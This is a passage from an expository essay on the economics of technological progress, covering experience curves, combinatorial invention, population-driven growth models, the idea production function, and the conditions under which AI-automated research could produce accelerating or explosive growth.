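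### Technologies whose costs rose

In the model of McNerney and colleagues, costs cannot rise, because the factory rejects every change that would raise them. Yet the cost of nuclear power has risen with experience in many countries. Atouife and Jenkins note that South Korea seems to be an exception, with evidence of successful local learning. If so, whether reactors get cheaper depends on how a country organises and regulates construction as well as on physics and design.

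Prices also rose for the clothing and other common goods bought by the army's Quartermaster Corps, so Lafond and colleagues left the Corps out of their main estimates. American industry had made such goods in large quantities before the war, so even heavy wartime orders added few doublings of cumulative output. Any gains from experience would have been small, and rising wages or material prices could easily have outweighed them.

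In other cases the product has changed. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of Indian firms in which unit costs in research-intensive industries tended to rise with experience, possibly because the firms used their research to make better products instead of cheaper ones. On an experience curve, a more expensive but much better product appears as a step backwards.

### Predicting a rate from a design

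McNerney and colleagues proposed testing their theory directly by collecting design structure matrices for several technologies, calculating d* for each, and comparing 1/d* with the exponents in the cost records. No one seems to have published a prediction of an exponent made this way before seeing the cost data. When Basnet and Magee looked for matrices in 2016, they found only one for a field whose rate of improvement was known, and making more would have required expensive interviews with many engineers.

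Even with better data, a matrix of a car's main systems and a matrix of its individual parts would usually give different values of d*. Nobody has an independent way to measure γ, and the exponent depends on the product of γ and d*, so an exponent of one third fits either three linked components with γ = 1 or one component with γ = 3. Researchers could assume that γ is the same everywhere, but then a failed prediction might mean only that this assumption was wrong.

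The nearest thing to a prediction comes from patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, divided American patents into 1,757 fields and estimated how fast each one improves. They scored each patent from 0 to 1 on how central it is in the network of citations linking it to earlier and later patents. Using 30 fields with measured rates, they fitted a formula that converts a field's average score into a yearly improvement rate. Ignoring a small statistical correction, an average score of 0.3 gives about 4% a year, 0.5 gives about 16% and 0.7 gives about 54%.

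The estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. The fastest fields Magee had measured improved by about 65% a year, so the highest estimates apply the formula far outside the range of the data used to develop it. Most of the estimates cannot be checked yet, because nobody has kept long performance records for much of software or medicine.

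Still, the formula gives a rate for a technology without using its past costs or performance. Wright's and Moore's laws cannot do this. In earlier work by Triulzi and colleagues, patent centrality had a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates, compared with 0.56 for the words about conflicting parts. Singh and colleagues suggest that fields with central patents may improve faster because they draw more on advances in other fields. If so, much of a technology's rate of improvement comes from outside its own design and factories.

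## New technologies as combinations of old ones

Arthur and Polak (2004) argue in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* that new technologies always consist of parts that already exist, and then become parts themselves. The sociologist William Ogburn had made the same observation in 1922. In Arthur and Polak's example, engineers in 1912 made an amplifier from the triode, an existing vacuum tube, and standard circuit parts. The amplifier let them build an oscillator, which generates pure waves, and they combined the two with other parts into radio transmitters and receivers. If new technologies arise this way, an advance in one field gives other fields more parts to combine, and the stock of technologies affects its own growth.

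### How fast the possibilities multiply

Ten elements can form 45 pairs, and n elements can form n(n − 1)/2, so 100 elements can form 4,950. Ten times as many elements thus give 110 times as many pairs. The number of possible groups of three rises even faster, from 120 to 161,700.

Suppose one pair of technologies in ten yields a useful new one, which can then be paired with others. A society with 20 technologies has 190 pairs to try, and trying them all brings it to 39 technologies. Further rounds bring it to 94, 457 and 10,440. Before long, each round roughly squares the number and divides it by 20. This is double exponential growth, which eventually exceeds any exponential. No technology's record shows this pattern for long, so something must limit combination.

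### Weitzman's limit

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compared inventors to an agricultural research station that crosses plant varieties to get better ones. He argued that the ultimate limit to growth is the capacity to develop possible ideas into usable ones, because there are always more than enough possible ideas.

In his model, recent additions to knowledge create H pairs that nobody has tried yet. Society spends a sum R on research, which comes to R/H per pair. Each pair becomes useful knowledge with a probability P that rises with the money spent on it, so the number of useful new ideas is

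H · P(R/H)

When H is very large, each pair gets very little money, and P is almost proportional to R/H. The number of new ideas, H × P, is then almost proportional to R alone. The table shows this for a research budget of $100 million, using an illustrative formula for P in which spending $1 million on a pair gives a 63% chance of success.

| Untried pairs | Spending per pair | Chance of success | Useful new ideas |
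|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | Almost 100% | 10 |
| 100 | $1 million | 63% | 63 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 1 million | $100 | 0.01% | 100 |

More pairs help a lot while they are scarce. Once they are plentiful, adding more hardly helps, and the yearly increase in knowledge is proportional to research spending. If research gets a fixed share of output, and output grows in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, which is the case φ = 1.

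Weitzman derived this case, which Kurzweil assumed, but the derivation itself assumes that the cost of developing a useful idea settles at a constant level. If ideas get more expensive to develop as knowledge grows, φ is below 1 and growth slows. A one-off improvement in research methods that halved the cost would make growth faster but still steady. For growth to keep accelerating, the cost would have to keep falling.

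Weitzman also fixed the shares of output that go to research and saving. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, let people choose them by weighing consumption now against consumption later. The chosen shares are constant in the long run, so the economy can still grow exponentially, but only if the return on investment is high enough to outweigh people's impatience. The economy must also start with enough capital. Below a certain threshold, it does no research or soon gives it up, and stagnates however many untried ideas it has.

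### Circuits built from circuits

Weitzman's model contains no actual inventions. Arthur, an economist, and Polak, a computer scientist, wanted to see whether combining simple technologies could produce complicated ones. Their technologies were logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0s and 1s into outputs by a fixed rule, so a computer can check exactly what any combination does.

Each run started with a single part, a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both its inputs are 1. Arthur and Polak also supplied a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding numbers of up to eight binary digits (bits). At every step the computer did the following:

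1. It picked between 2 and 12 existing circuits and wired them together at random.
2. It compared what the new circuit did with the list of needs.
3. It kept the circuit if this came closer to meeting some need than any existing circuit, or did the same job at lower cost.
4. It treated a circuit it had kept as a single part for later combinations.

After 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours, the computer had produced circuits as complicated as one that adds two 4-bit numbers. With a shorter list focused on adders, it found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. More than 10^177,554 different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs as that adder, so chance alone cannot explain the result.

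The computer could build complex circuits because it met simpler needs first. One of these was a full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the short list of needs, the computer did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Partial successes also helped. In one case, the computer kept a circuit that got two of the three output digits of a 2-bit sum right, and later completed it by correcting the third.

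Arthur reports in *The Nature of Technology* that progress came in bursts, with little happening for long periods until a key circuit appeared and others quickly followed. A full adder might arrive after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders soon after. Better circuits also replaced older ones. If an obsolete circuit was the only one that used some part, that part fell out of use too, and so did its own parts, much as the end of horse transport ruined carriage makers and blacksmiths. Most of these collapses were small and a few were large. Their sizes roughly followed a power law, although the network was too small to establish this firmly.

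The simulation supplies part of the mechanism that Kurzweil's succession of paradigms lacks. A new method can be ready when an old one reaches its limits because people have already paid for its parts for other reasons, as buyers of portable radios did for the transistor. The simulation also suggests that the succession could fail if nobody had a reason to make an intermediate part.

Arthur and Polak wrote the simulation's list of needs themselves and chose an orderly one, in which large adders consist of small adders. When they used random functions as needs instead, the computer often failed to meet them. In an economy, needs come from customers, armies and governments, and each new technology creates more needs. The simulation's steps also don't correspond to any number of years, so it shows a pattern of bursts and an order of events, which varied from run to run, but no growth rate.

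### How cultures accumulate tools

Researchers who study cultural evolution arrived at a similar mechanism. Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, started from historical records in which the number of poems, musical works or scientific discoveries grows exponentially. They found that such growth requires existing culture to make people more creative. Passing culture on is not enough, because if each generation invents ten things and forgets nothing, the stock grows by only ten per generation.

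*Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) models how this might happen. In its simulations, people invent tools in three ways. Rare "lucky leaps", such as the first fishing net, don't depend on what people already have. A leap prompts a toolkit of related tools, such as a weight to sink the net. People can also combine a leap with existing tools. The table gives the size of the repertoire if people lose no tools, each toolkit has ten tools and every possible combination is useful.

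| Sources of tools | After 10 leaps | After 20 leaps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaps only | 10 | 20 | Linear |
| Leaps and toolkits | 110 | 220 | Linear |
| Leaps and pairs of leaps | 55 | 210 | Polynomial |
| Leaps, each combined with every existing tool | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | Exponential |

Useless combinations lower the numbers without changing the kind of growth. In one simulation, only a fifth of combinations were useful, and people discarded the rest at once. In the last row of the table, this would mean that each leap enlarges the repertoire by about 20% instead of doubling it, which is still exponential growth. If combinations can also count as leaps and open up new combinations, growth is sometimes faster than exponential. Whether growth is linear or something like a singularity therefore depends on a rule about what can combine with what, and archaeologists cannot infer that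 rule from a collection of stone tools.

The simulated societies also lost tools. A tool was more likely to disappear if few people knew it, and when a leap disappeared, so did the tools that depended on it. For a wide range of settings, the repertoire stopped growing at a ceiling that depended on population size. The way people shared knowledge also mattered. A group of 100 in which ten people knew every tool and the rest knew half ended up with about as many tools as an undivided group of fewer than 75.

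The effort of learning may also limit cultural complexity. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* modifies an earlier model in which culture grows more complex at a steady pace forever. When more complex knowledge takes more effort to learn, complexity levels off, because each generation spends its effort learning what earlier generations knew. The modified model does not reproduce the early exponential growth seen in real records, so it can at most describe a limit on some other mechanism of growth.

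Kolodny and colleagues also proposed that such leaps explain why the archaeological record shows long quiet periods and sudden bursts. In a follow-up, *Game-Changing Innovations*, they conceded that waiting for the next leap probably explains the small, frequent bursts but is less likely to explain the rare major upheavals.

### Combinations in patents and medicines

Patent records can be used to count how many inventions combine technologies. American patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, choosing from about 161,000 codes. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) found that 77% of patents from 1790 to 2010 had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% at the end of the period.

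Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept pace with patents. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination and 40% reused an old one. (The slowdown in codes may be partly an artefact. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents that fit, so a technology can appear in the record long before anyone gave it a code.)

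The number of possible combinations was far larger than the number in use, and the gap widened as inventors combined more codes at a time. If the supply of possible combinations had limited the pace of invention, new combinations should have grown faster than patents. They grew only in proportion to patents, as expected if Weitzman was right that effort is the limit. The 40% reuse rate also shows that inventors don't search at random, since random choices from so many possibilities would almost never coincide. The simulations are unrealistic in this respect.

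Codes identify the parts of an invention only roughly, but chemists can name the parts of a drug exactly. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and 13% introduced a new group. Novelty became rarer over time.

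Teng then fitted a model of competing firms to these data. In the model, if firms can't recombine, growth falls by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero. It reaches zero because the model assumes that firms looking for new groups increasingly find ones that others have already found. The data also come from only one kind of medicine, and the results might differ in a field with fewer standard parts.

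### Counting inventions and weighing them

Counting inventions gives a slightly better hinge the same weight as the transistor. Youn and colleagues state that their study does not address the quality of inventions, and Kolodny and colleagues use the number of tools as a proxy for a culture's complexity. In Teng's data on drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new functional group drew a stronger stock market reaction and more citations in later patents, so the 13% with a new group contributed more than their number suggests.

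Programming contests give a cleaner measure of value, because every entry gets a score. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 14 years of contests in which entrants could copy one another's code. Successful small changes to the current best entry outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1, and the results of leaps varied much more. As people refined the leading solution, entries became more alike, which left less variety to combine. Unlike an economy, however, a contest has a single fixed goal.

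The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, considers the case where only the best combination counts. Suppose that ingredients can form recipes in any combination, and that each recipe's value is a random draw. With 10 ingredients there are about a thousand recipes, and with 20 about a million. If the values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which makes very good recipes extremely rare, the best of a thousand is worth about 7.5 and the best of a million about 14.4. A thousand times as many recipes make the best one only about twice as good. So if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the value of the best recipe also grows only exponentially, even though the number of recipes grows much faster.

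That result depends on how rare the very good recipes are. If recipes worth twice as much are only four times as rare, the best of a million is worth about 32 times the best of a thousand. Exponential growth in ingredients then makes the best recipe improve faster than exponentially. In Muth's random search for cheaper methods, a thousand times as many trials cut the cost to a thousandth, an even larger improvement. The relevant distribution is that of untried combinations, so past inventions are an uncertain guide to it.

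Combination explains why technological change can lead to further change, but other factors determine the rate. Jones's model requires a growing supply of ingredients, and a recipe improves nothing until somebody evaluates it. In Weitzman's model, the rate depends on the cost of developing an idea and on how much a society can spend on development, which depends on how many people it has to do the work.

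## Population, research effort and the growth of knowledge

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, based their 1960 formula for world population on 24 estimates going back to the time of Christ. With N as the population in billions and t as the date, it is

N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the formula, each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite. Starting from 1960, the population should have doubled in 34 years, then in another 17 and then in another eight. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that it should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

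The formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%, which is close for records that go back two thousand years. The final date was much less certain, with a margin of five and a half years on either side. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that von Foerster chose 13 November as a joke, because it was his birthday. (The fitted value does fall in mid-November.)

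The table compares the formula with the actual population. The figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), and the later ones are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth over the next decade, formula | Yearly growth over the next decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
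| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

In the 1970s, population growth fell below what the formula predicted, but the population itself was already larger than predicted and stayed so until about 1993. Accounts therefore disagree about when the forecast failed. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", although growth had been slowing for about two decades. For 2024 the formula gave 63 billion people, while the United Nations (2024) estimated 8.2 billion.

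### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues defended their formula by contrasting people with fruit flies. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as their numbers rise. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with the hazards of nature. But the argument did not explain how a larger group would lower deaths or raise births, so they had to take the growth rate from the population curve.

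The economist Michael Kremer supplied the missing steps. His model starts with food. People work a fixed amount of land with technology A, and their total output is

output = A · P^α

where P is the population. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore A / P^(1−α). Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises when output per person is above a certain level and falls when it is below, so people always return to that level. He puts 1 − α, the share of output due to land, at about one third. Population is then proportional to the cube of technology. A 10% improvement in technology feeds 33% more people, who live no better than their parents did.

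The model's other half concerns inventions. A new plough costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and all of them can use every one. Technology then grows at the rate g · P, where g measures research productivity per person. Since population grows three times as fast as technology, its own growth rate is 3g · P, and the number of people added each year is

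dP/dt = 3g · P²

The solution is von Foerster's hyperbola. This derivation uses nothing from the population record except the value of g.

Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the Malthusian half separately in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. Better land and more advanced technology were associated with denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards, as Malthusian theory predicts.

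To test the whole model, Kremer used 37 estimates of world population going back a million years. The population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.04% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.07% a year until 1600. In the 1960s the rate was 2%. In his regression, yearly growth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. Von Foerster's curve implies almost the same figure, 0.55 points.

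Estimates of prehistoric populations involve much guesswork. Kremer argues that early growth was so slow that even large proportional errors make little difference, and that random errors would hide the relationship rather than create it. Showing that population was the cause is harder. When Kremer replaced population with a suitably chosen exponential function of the date, that function could explain the record just as well, as could anything else that sped up over the millennia.

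### Regions cut off by rising seas

To test his model, Kremer needed places that could not share inventions. Comparing modern countries proves little, because a country like Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but uses technology from all over the world. The end of the ice age provided a better test. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Under his model, larger regions should have developed faster because they started with more people.

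| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set g) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | 0.031 |

The regions' order of technological development matched their order of size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if size had no effect, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

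The numerical fit is much worse. The model predicts a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and it needs a value of g about six times as high as the one from the population record. With that value, the same formula also gives the Old World a singularity, with infinite population, in about 1575. Larger regions also have more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, so size may be a proxy for these species. Jared Diamond later made them central to his explanation of the same differences. Still, the regional evidence rules out the idea that technology simply sped up with time everywhere, because the five regions had equally long to develop.

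Population may also matter less than the rewards for inventing. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Charles Jones (1999) simulated a similar loop between people and ideas, trying to reproduce thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by two centuries of rapid improvement. In the simulation, the most important factor in this shift was a rise in the share of output going to inventors, for example through property rights. Kremer's model leaves this out because it treats research productivity, g, as a constant.

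### Why the pattern broke

Kremer's simple model assumes that population catches up with technology immediately. In the model, annual population growth rises by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. That implies growth of about 1.6% with 3 billion people, 2.1% with 4 billion and 4.2% with 8 billion, but world population has never grown much faster than 2% a year. Once technology improved faster than population grew, output per person began to rise, and richer people behaved differently.

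In the fuller version of his model, Kremer lets population growth rise with income at first and then fall. He takes several reasons for the fall from other economists. When wages rise, especially women's, parents give up more income to spend time on their children. Parents with more education tend to have fewer children, and families may also depend less on their children for support. With this change, the model produces accelerating growth for most of history and then a slowdown without famine or disaster. But the slowdown was already visible when Kremer was writing in 1993, so he was explaining it rather than forecasting it.

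Other models of the time ended the acceleration differently. Sandberg describes one that Rein Taagepera published in 1979, in which additional people speed up technology only while the population is small. Technology raises the birth surplus towards a maximum, and the population uses up resources that it cannot replace. If the resources run out first, the population levels off and probably shrinks. If societies learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues. If the population becomes large while resources remain, growth is double exponential. None of the three outcomes results from families deciding to have fewer children.

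Andrey Korotayev's model combines a logistic curve for population with a growing ceiling:

dP/dt = r · (b · A − P) · P

dA/dt = c · P · A

Here r, b and c are constants. The population can grow until it reaches b · A, the number of people that technology can support, and a larger population raises this ceiling faster. Without further limits, the solutions to the two equations reach infinity at a finite date. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, extrapolated this kind of growth to a singularity around 2040, even though population had already stopped following the curve. According to Sandberg, he thought that parents had switched to having fewer children and investing more in each, so that technology would take over the role that population size had played. That may be true, but a model is very hard to test if it can be reinterpreted in this way when its best-documented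 trend ends.

Cohen says in Gibbs's article that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." The omission was easy to make because most people had lived near subsistence for thousands of years, so the record contained almost no information about what richer people would do. The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed holding families to just above two children, but they expected governments to need laws or heavy taxes to do it.

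Income does not explain the whole decline in fertility. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) found falling fertility in 219 of 236 countries and territories. Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026) reports that some of the fastest falls were in middle-income countries. Women in Thailand now have fewer than one child on average, and women in Tunisia have about 1.5.

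Small changes in behaviour can have large effects on fertility. In one example, 100 women have 180 children. If 11 more women have no children, 13 more have only one, and nobody has four, the total falls to 130, even though three quarters of the women do exactly what they did before. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, suggests that modern life makes it easy to have no children and hard to have a third. According to The Freedom Frequency, he considers this explanation speculative and the puzzle unsolved. A model in which fertility depends on income alone would therefore also have failed to predict much of the recent decline.

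### How many researchers steady growth needs

Since most modern inventions come from people paid to do research, later models count researchers instead of the whole population. The standard equation, the idea production function, is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

where A is knowledge, L the number of researchers and δ (delta) a constant. The exponent φ is again the returns to knowledge, and λ (lambda) says how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate one another's work.

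In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which λ and φ are both 1. Knowledge then grows at the rate δ · L, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. But Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, while productivity growth stayed level or fell.

Jones proposed that φ is below 1. Dividing the equation by A gives

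growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

The denominator gets larger as knowledge accumulates, so growth stays steady only if the numerator keeps up. When the number of researchers grows at the rate n, both grow equally fast if

growth rate = λ · n / (1 − φ)

The table shows what this means when λ is 1.

| φ | Growth of knowledge with a constant number of researchers | Growth of knowledge if researchers increase by 4% a year |
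|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady | Rises without limit |
| 0.5 | Falls towards zero | Settles at 8% a year |
| 0 | Falls towards zero | Settles at 4% a year |
| −1 | Falls towards zero | Settles at 2% a year |

If φ is below 1, a larger but constant number of researchers raises the level of knowledge without changing its long-run growth rate. Steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising.

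Kremer combined Jones's equation with the long population record. He assumed that modern technology grows by 2% a year and the population of advanced economies by 1%, and obtained φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2. So the acceleration before 1960 did not require φ above 1. Better technology fed more people, who produced more inventions, and this feedback was enough to make growth hyperbolic even though each discovery helped the next only moderately. The population record alone would also fit a model in which φ is about 4 and population has no effect on technology. Kremer rejected that model because each doubling of technology would make growth eight times as fast, and growth did not accelerate like that after the Second World War.

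The feedback loop between population and technology broke once better technology stopped producing more people. The number of researchers could still grow for other reasons, such as longer education or a larger share of workers in research. In a 2002 paper, Jones attributed about 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 to these two changes. Neither can continue forever, because years of schooling are limited by the human lifespan and not everyone can be a researcher.

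### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, examines how much research each unit of growth requires. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, calculated as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. In Romer's model, research productivity is constant.

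| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Time for research productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn and soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7 to 9 years |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 13 years |

For the whole economy, research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of the fall came from a 23-fold rise in research effort, and the rest came from growth slowing to a little over half its earlier rate. The crop figures count only research aimed at more productive seeds. When crop research is counted more broadly, its productivity fell more slowly.

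Bloom and colleagues call ideas "harder to find" when each researcher produces less percentage growth. A chip researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971. But chips in 2014 already had about three million times as many transistors, so the percentage gain per researcher was one-eighteenth as large. If λ is 1, these figures imply that φ was about 0.8 for chips, meaning that earlier discoveries helped later research a great deal. Each doubling of transistors per chip took only about 14% more research than the one before. For the whole economy, the same assumption gives a φ of about −2, and each doubling of productivity would take eight or nine times as much research as the last.

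The estimates of φ are less certain than the trend they are based on. Data showing steady growth determine only the ratio λ / (1 − φ), so if λ were 0.5 instead of 1, φ for chips would be 0.9. Researchers would be duplicating more work, but ideas would not be getting harder to find as quickly.

Critics have questioned both parts of the ratio. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the measure of effort is too high because firms hired people with less talent for research as research employment grew. The average researcher would then have become less productive even if ideas had stayed equally easy to find. Research spending is also an imprecise measure for any single product. A chip maker's research budget, for example, covers work on speed and power use as well as density.

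Productivity statistics are a poor measure of ideas, because they also reflect business cycles, competition and the way statisticians value new products. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort et al., 2025) instead tracks the patents of American firms over 46 years. It finds that patents per researcher rose and that high-quality patents did not decline across firms in general. The link between patents and firms' growth stayed fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patenting weakened. Patents are an imperfect measure too, since firms can patent more without inventing more. If the paper is right, the economy still gets less growth per researcher, but largely for reasons other than a decline in the ideas each researcher produces.

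Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If so, its percentage growth rate should fall over time. But this doesn't fully explain the fall in research productivity, because if 23 times as much research effort produces the same yearly gain, each researcher still adds less. Unmeasured growth is also unlikely to explain it. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the American economy would have to be improving 23 times as fast as it did in the 1930s.

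Alternatively, research may run into diminishing returns on each product but escape them by moving to new ones. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual firms and the whole economy as well as at chips and crops. They found falling research productivity in most of the firms too. New products have not made up for the decline on old ones, at least in officially measured growth.

### What a steady exponential can hide

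Suppose that λ is 1 and φ is 0.8. If the industry had kept research at its 1971 level, the chip figures suggest that the number of transistors per chip would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight. The actual record is a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which doesn't show that research effort was rising by about 7% a year.

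Anyone who extends Moore's law is also forecasting, usually without saying so, that spending on chip research will keep doubling every ten years. That depends on investors, governments and customers, so the forecast can fail for reasons unrelated to physics. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on chip research has to double about every 18 years. The steady rates of improvement that Farmer and Lafond found in other technologies may also depend on rising research effort, but cost records alone cannot show whether they do.

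The number of researchers is likely to grow more slowly in future. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Countries that now send few people into research could send many more, which might keep the number of researchers rising for decades after the population peaks. In Jones's equation, this only postpones the slowdown. If φ is below 1, growth eventually falls towards zero once the number of researchers stops rising, unless something other than people, such as AI, can do the research.

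## Acceleration when AI does the research

A company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. If the copies can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on births and schooling, so growth could escape the slowdown that Jones's equation implies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger research and development workforce, which builds still better AI systems. But the loop alone does not guarantee acceleration. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and the chip industry still had to keep increasing its research effort to sustain a constant rate of progress.

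### The gap in Good's argument

I. J. Good assumed that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people in every intellectual activity, and that designing machines is one of those activities. These premises imply that such a machine could design better machines than people can. But they do not establish that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as Good wrote, because they do not specify how long each new design would take.

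Suppose every machine works twice as fast as the one that designed it, and the first design takes a year. If each design takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and infinitely many designs fit into four years. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes a year and a half and the third more than two years, so the machines keep improving, but ever more slowly. Good's premises are true in both cases, so he needed a further premise, that each gain in ability increases the speed of design by a larger factor than the work increases.

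In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, which holds that a designer that becomes more intelligent always gets better, in the same proportion, at designing intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing comparable. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the proportion would hold through a long series of improvements. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such systems.

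In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that AI improves at a rate equal to the quality-weighted design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. In his model, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity after eighteen. *Summary*, Riley Harris's account of Thorstad's paper, explains that design effort grew throughout the period when the capacity of computers doubled every 18 months, so the steady doubling was a sign of rising difficulty. This undercuts Bostrom's most promising evidence, which assumed that the effort had been roughly constant and that smarter designers should therefore shorten the doubling time.

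### What changes when machines replace researchers

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper from 2017, put machines in place of people in the idea production function:

dA/dt = K · A^φ

Here A is knowledge, K is the stock of machines and φ is the returns to knowledge. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy builds more machines, so K grows along with A. If K simply equals A, the right-hand side becomes A^(1+φ), and growth is hyperbolic whenever φ is above 0. With a constant number of human researchers instead of full automation, φ would have to be above 1. Data on research collected by Bloom and colleagues imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips, which would be enough for hyperbolic growth under full automation, and about −2 for the whole American economy, which would not.

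This result requires machines to do every research task. If some tasks still need people and nothing can stand in for them, automating more of the others gives knowledge a one-off boost and leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a constant number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. That is enough for steady exponential growth but not for acceleration. (If tasks can partly replace one another, growth can become infinite at a finite date with only half of them automated. One step in the published proof was wrong, and the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.)

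### When a loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out a similar condition for AI companies in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would speed up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power ("compute").

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

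The quantity that researchers improve is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. For a model that predicts text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, better algorithms cut the compute needed about 700-fold by 2026. Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways:

- Earlier improvements make further ones easier or harder to find, as in Jones's equation. Call this elasticity a.
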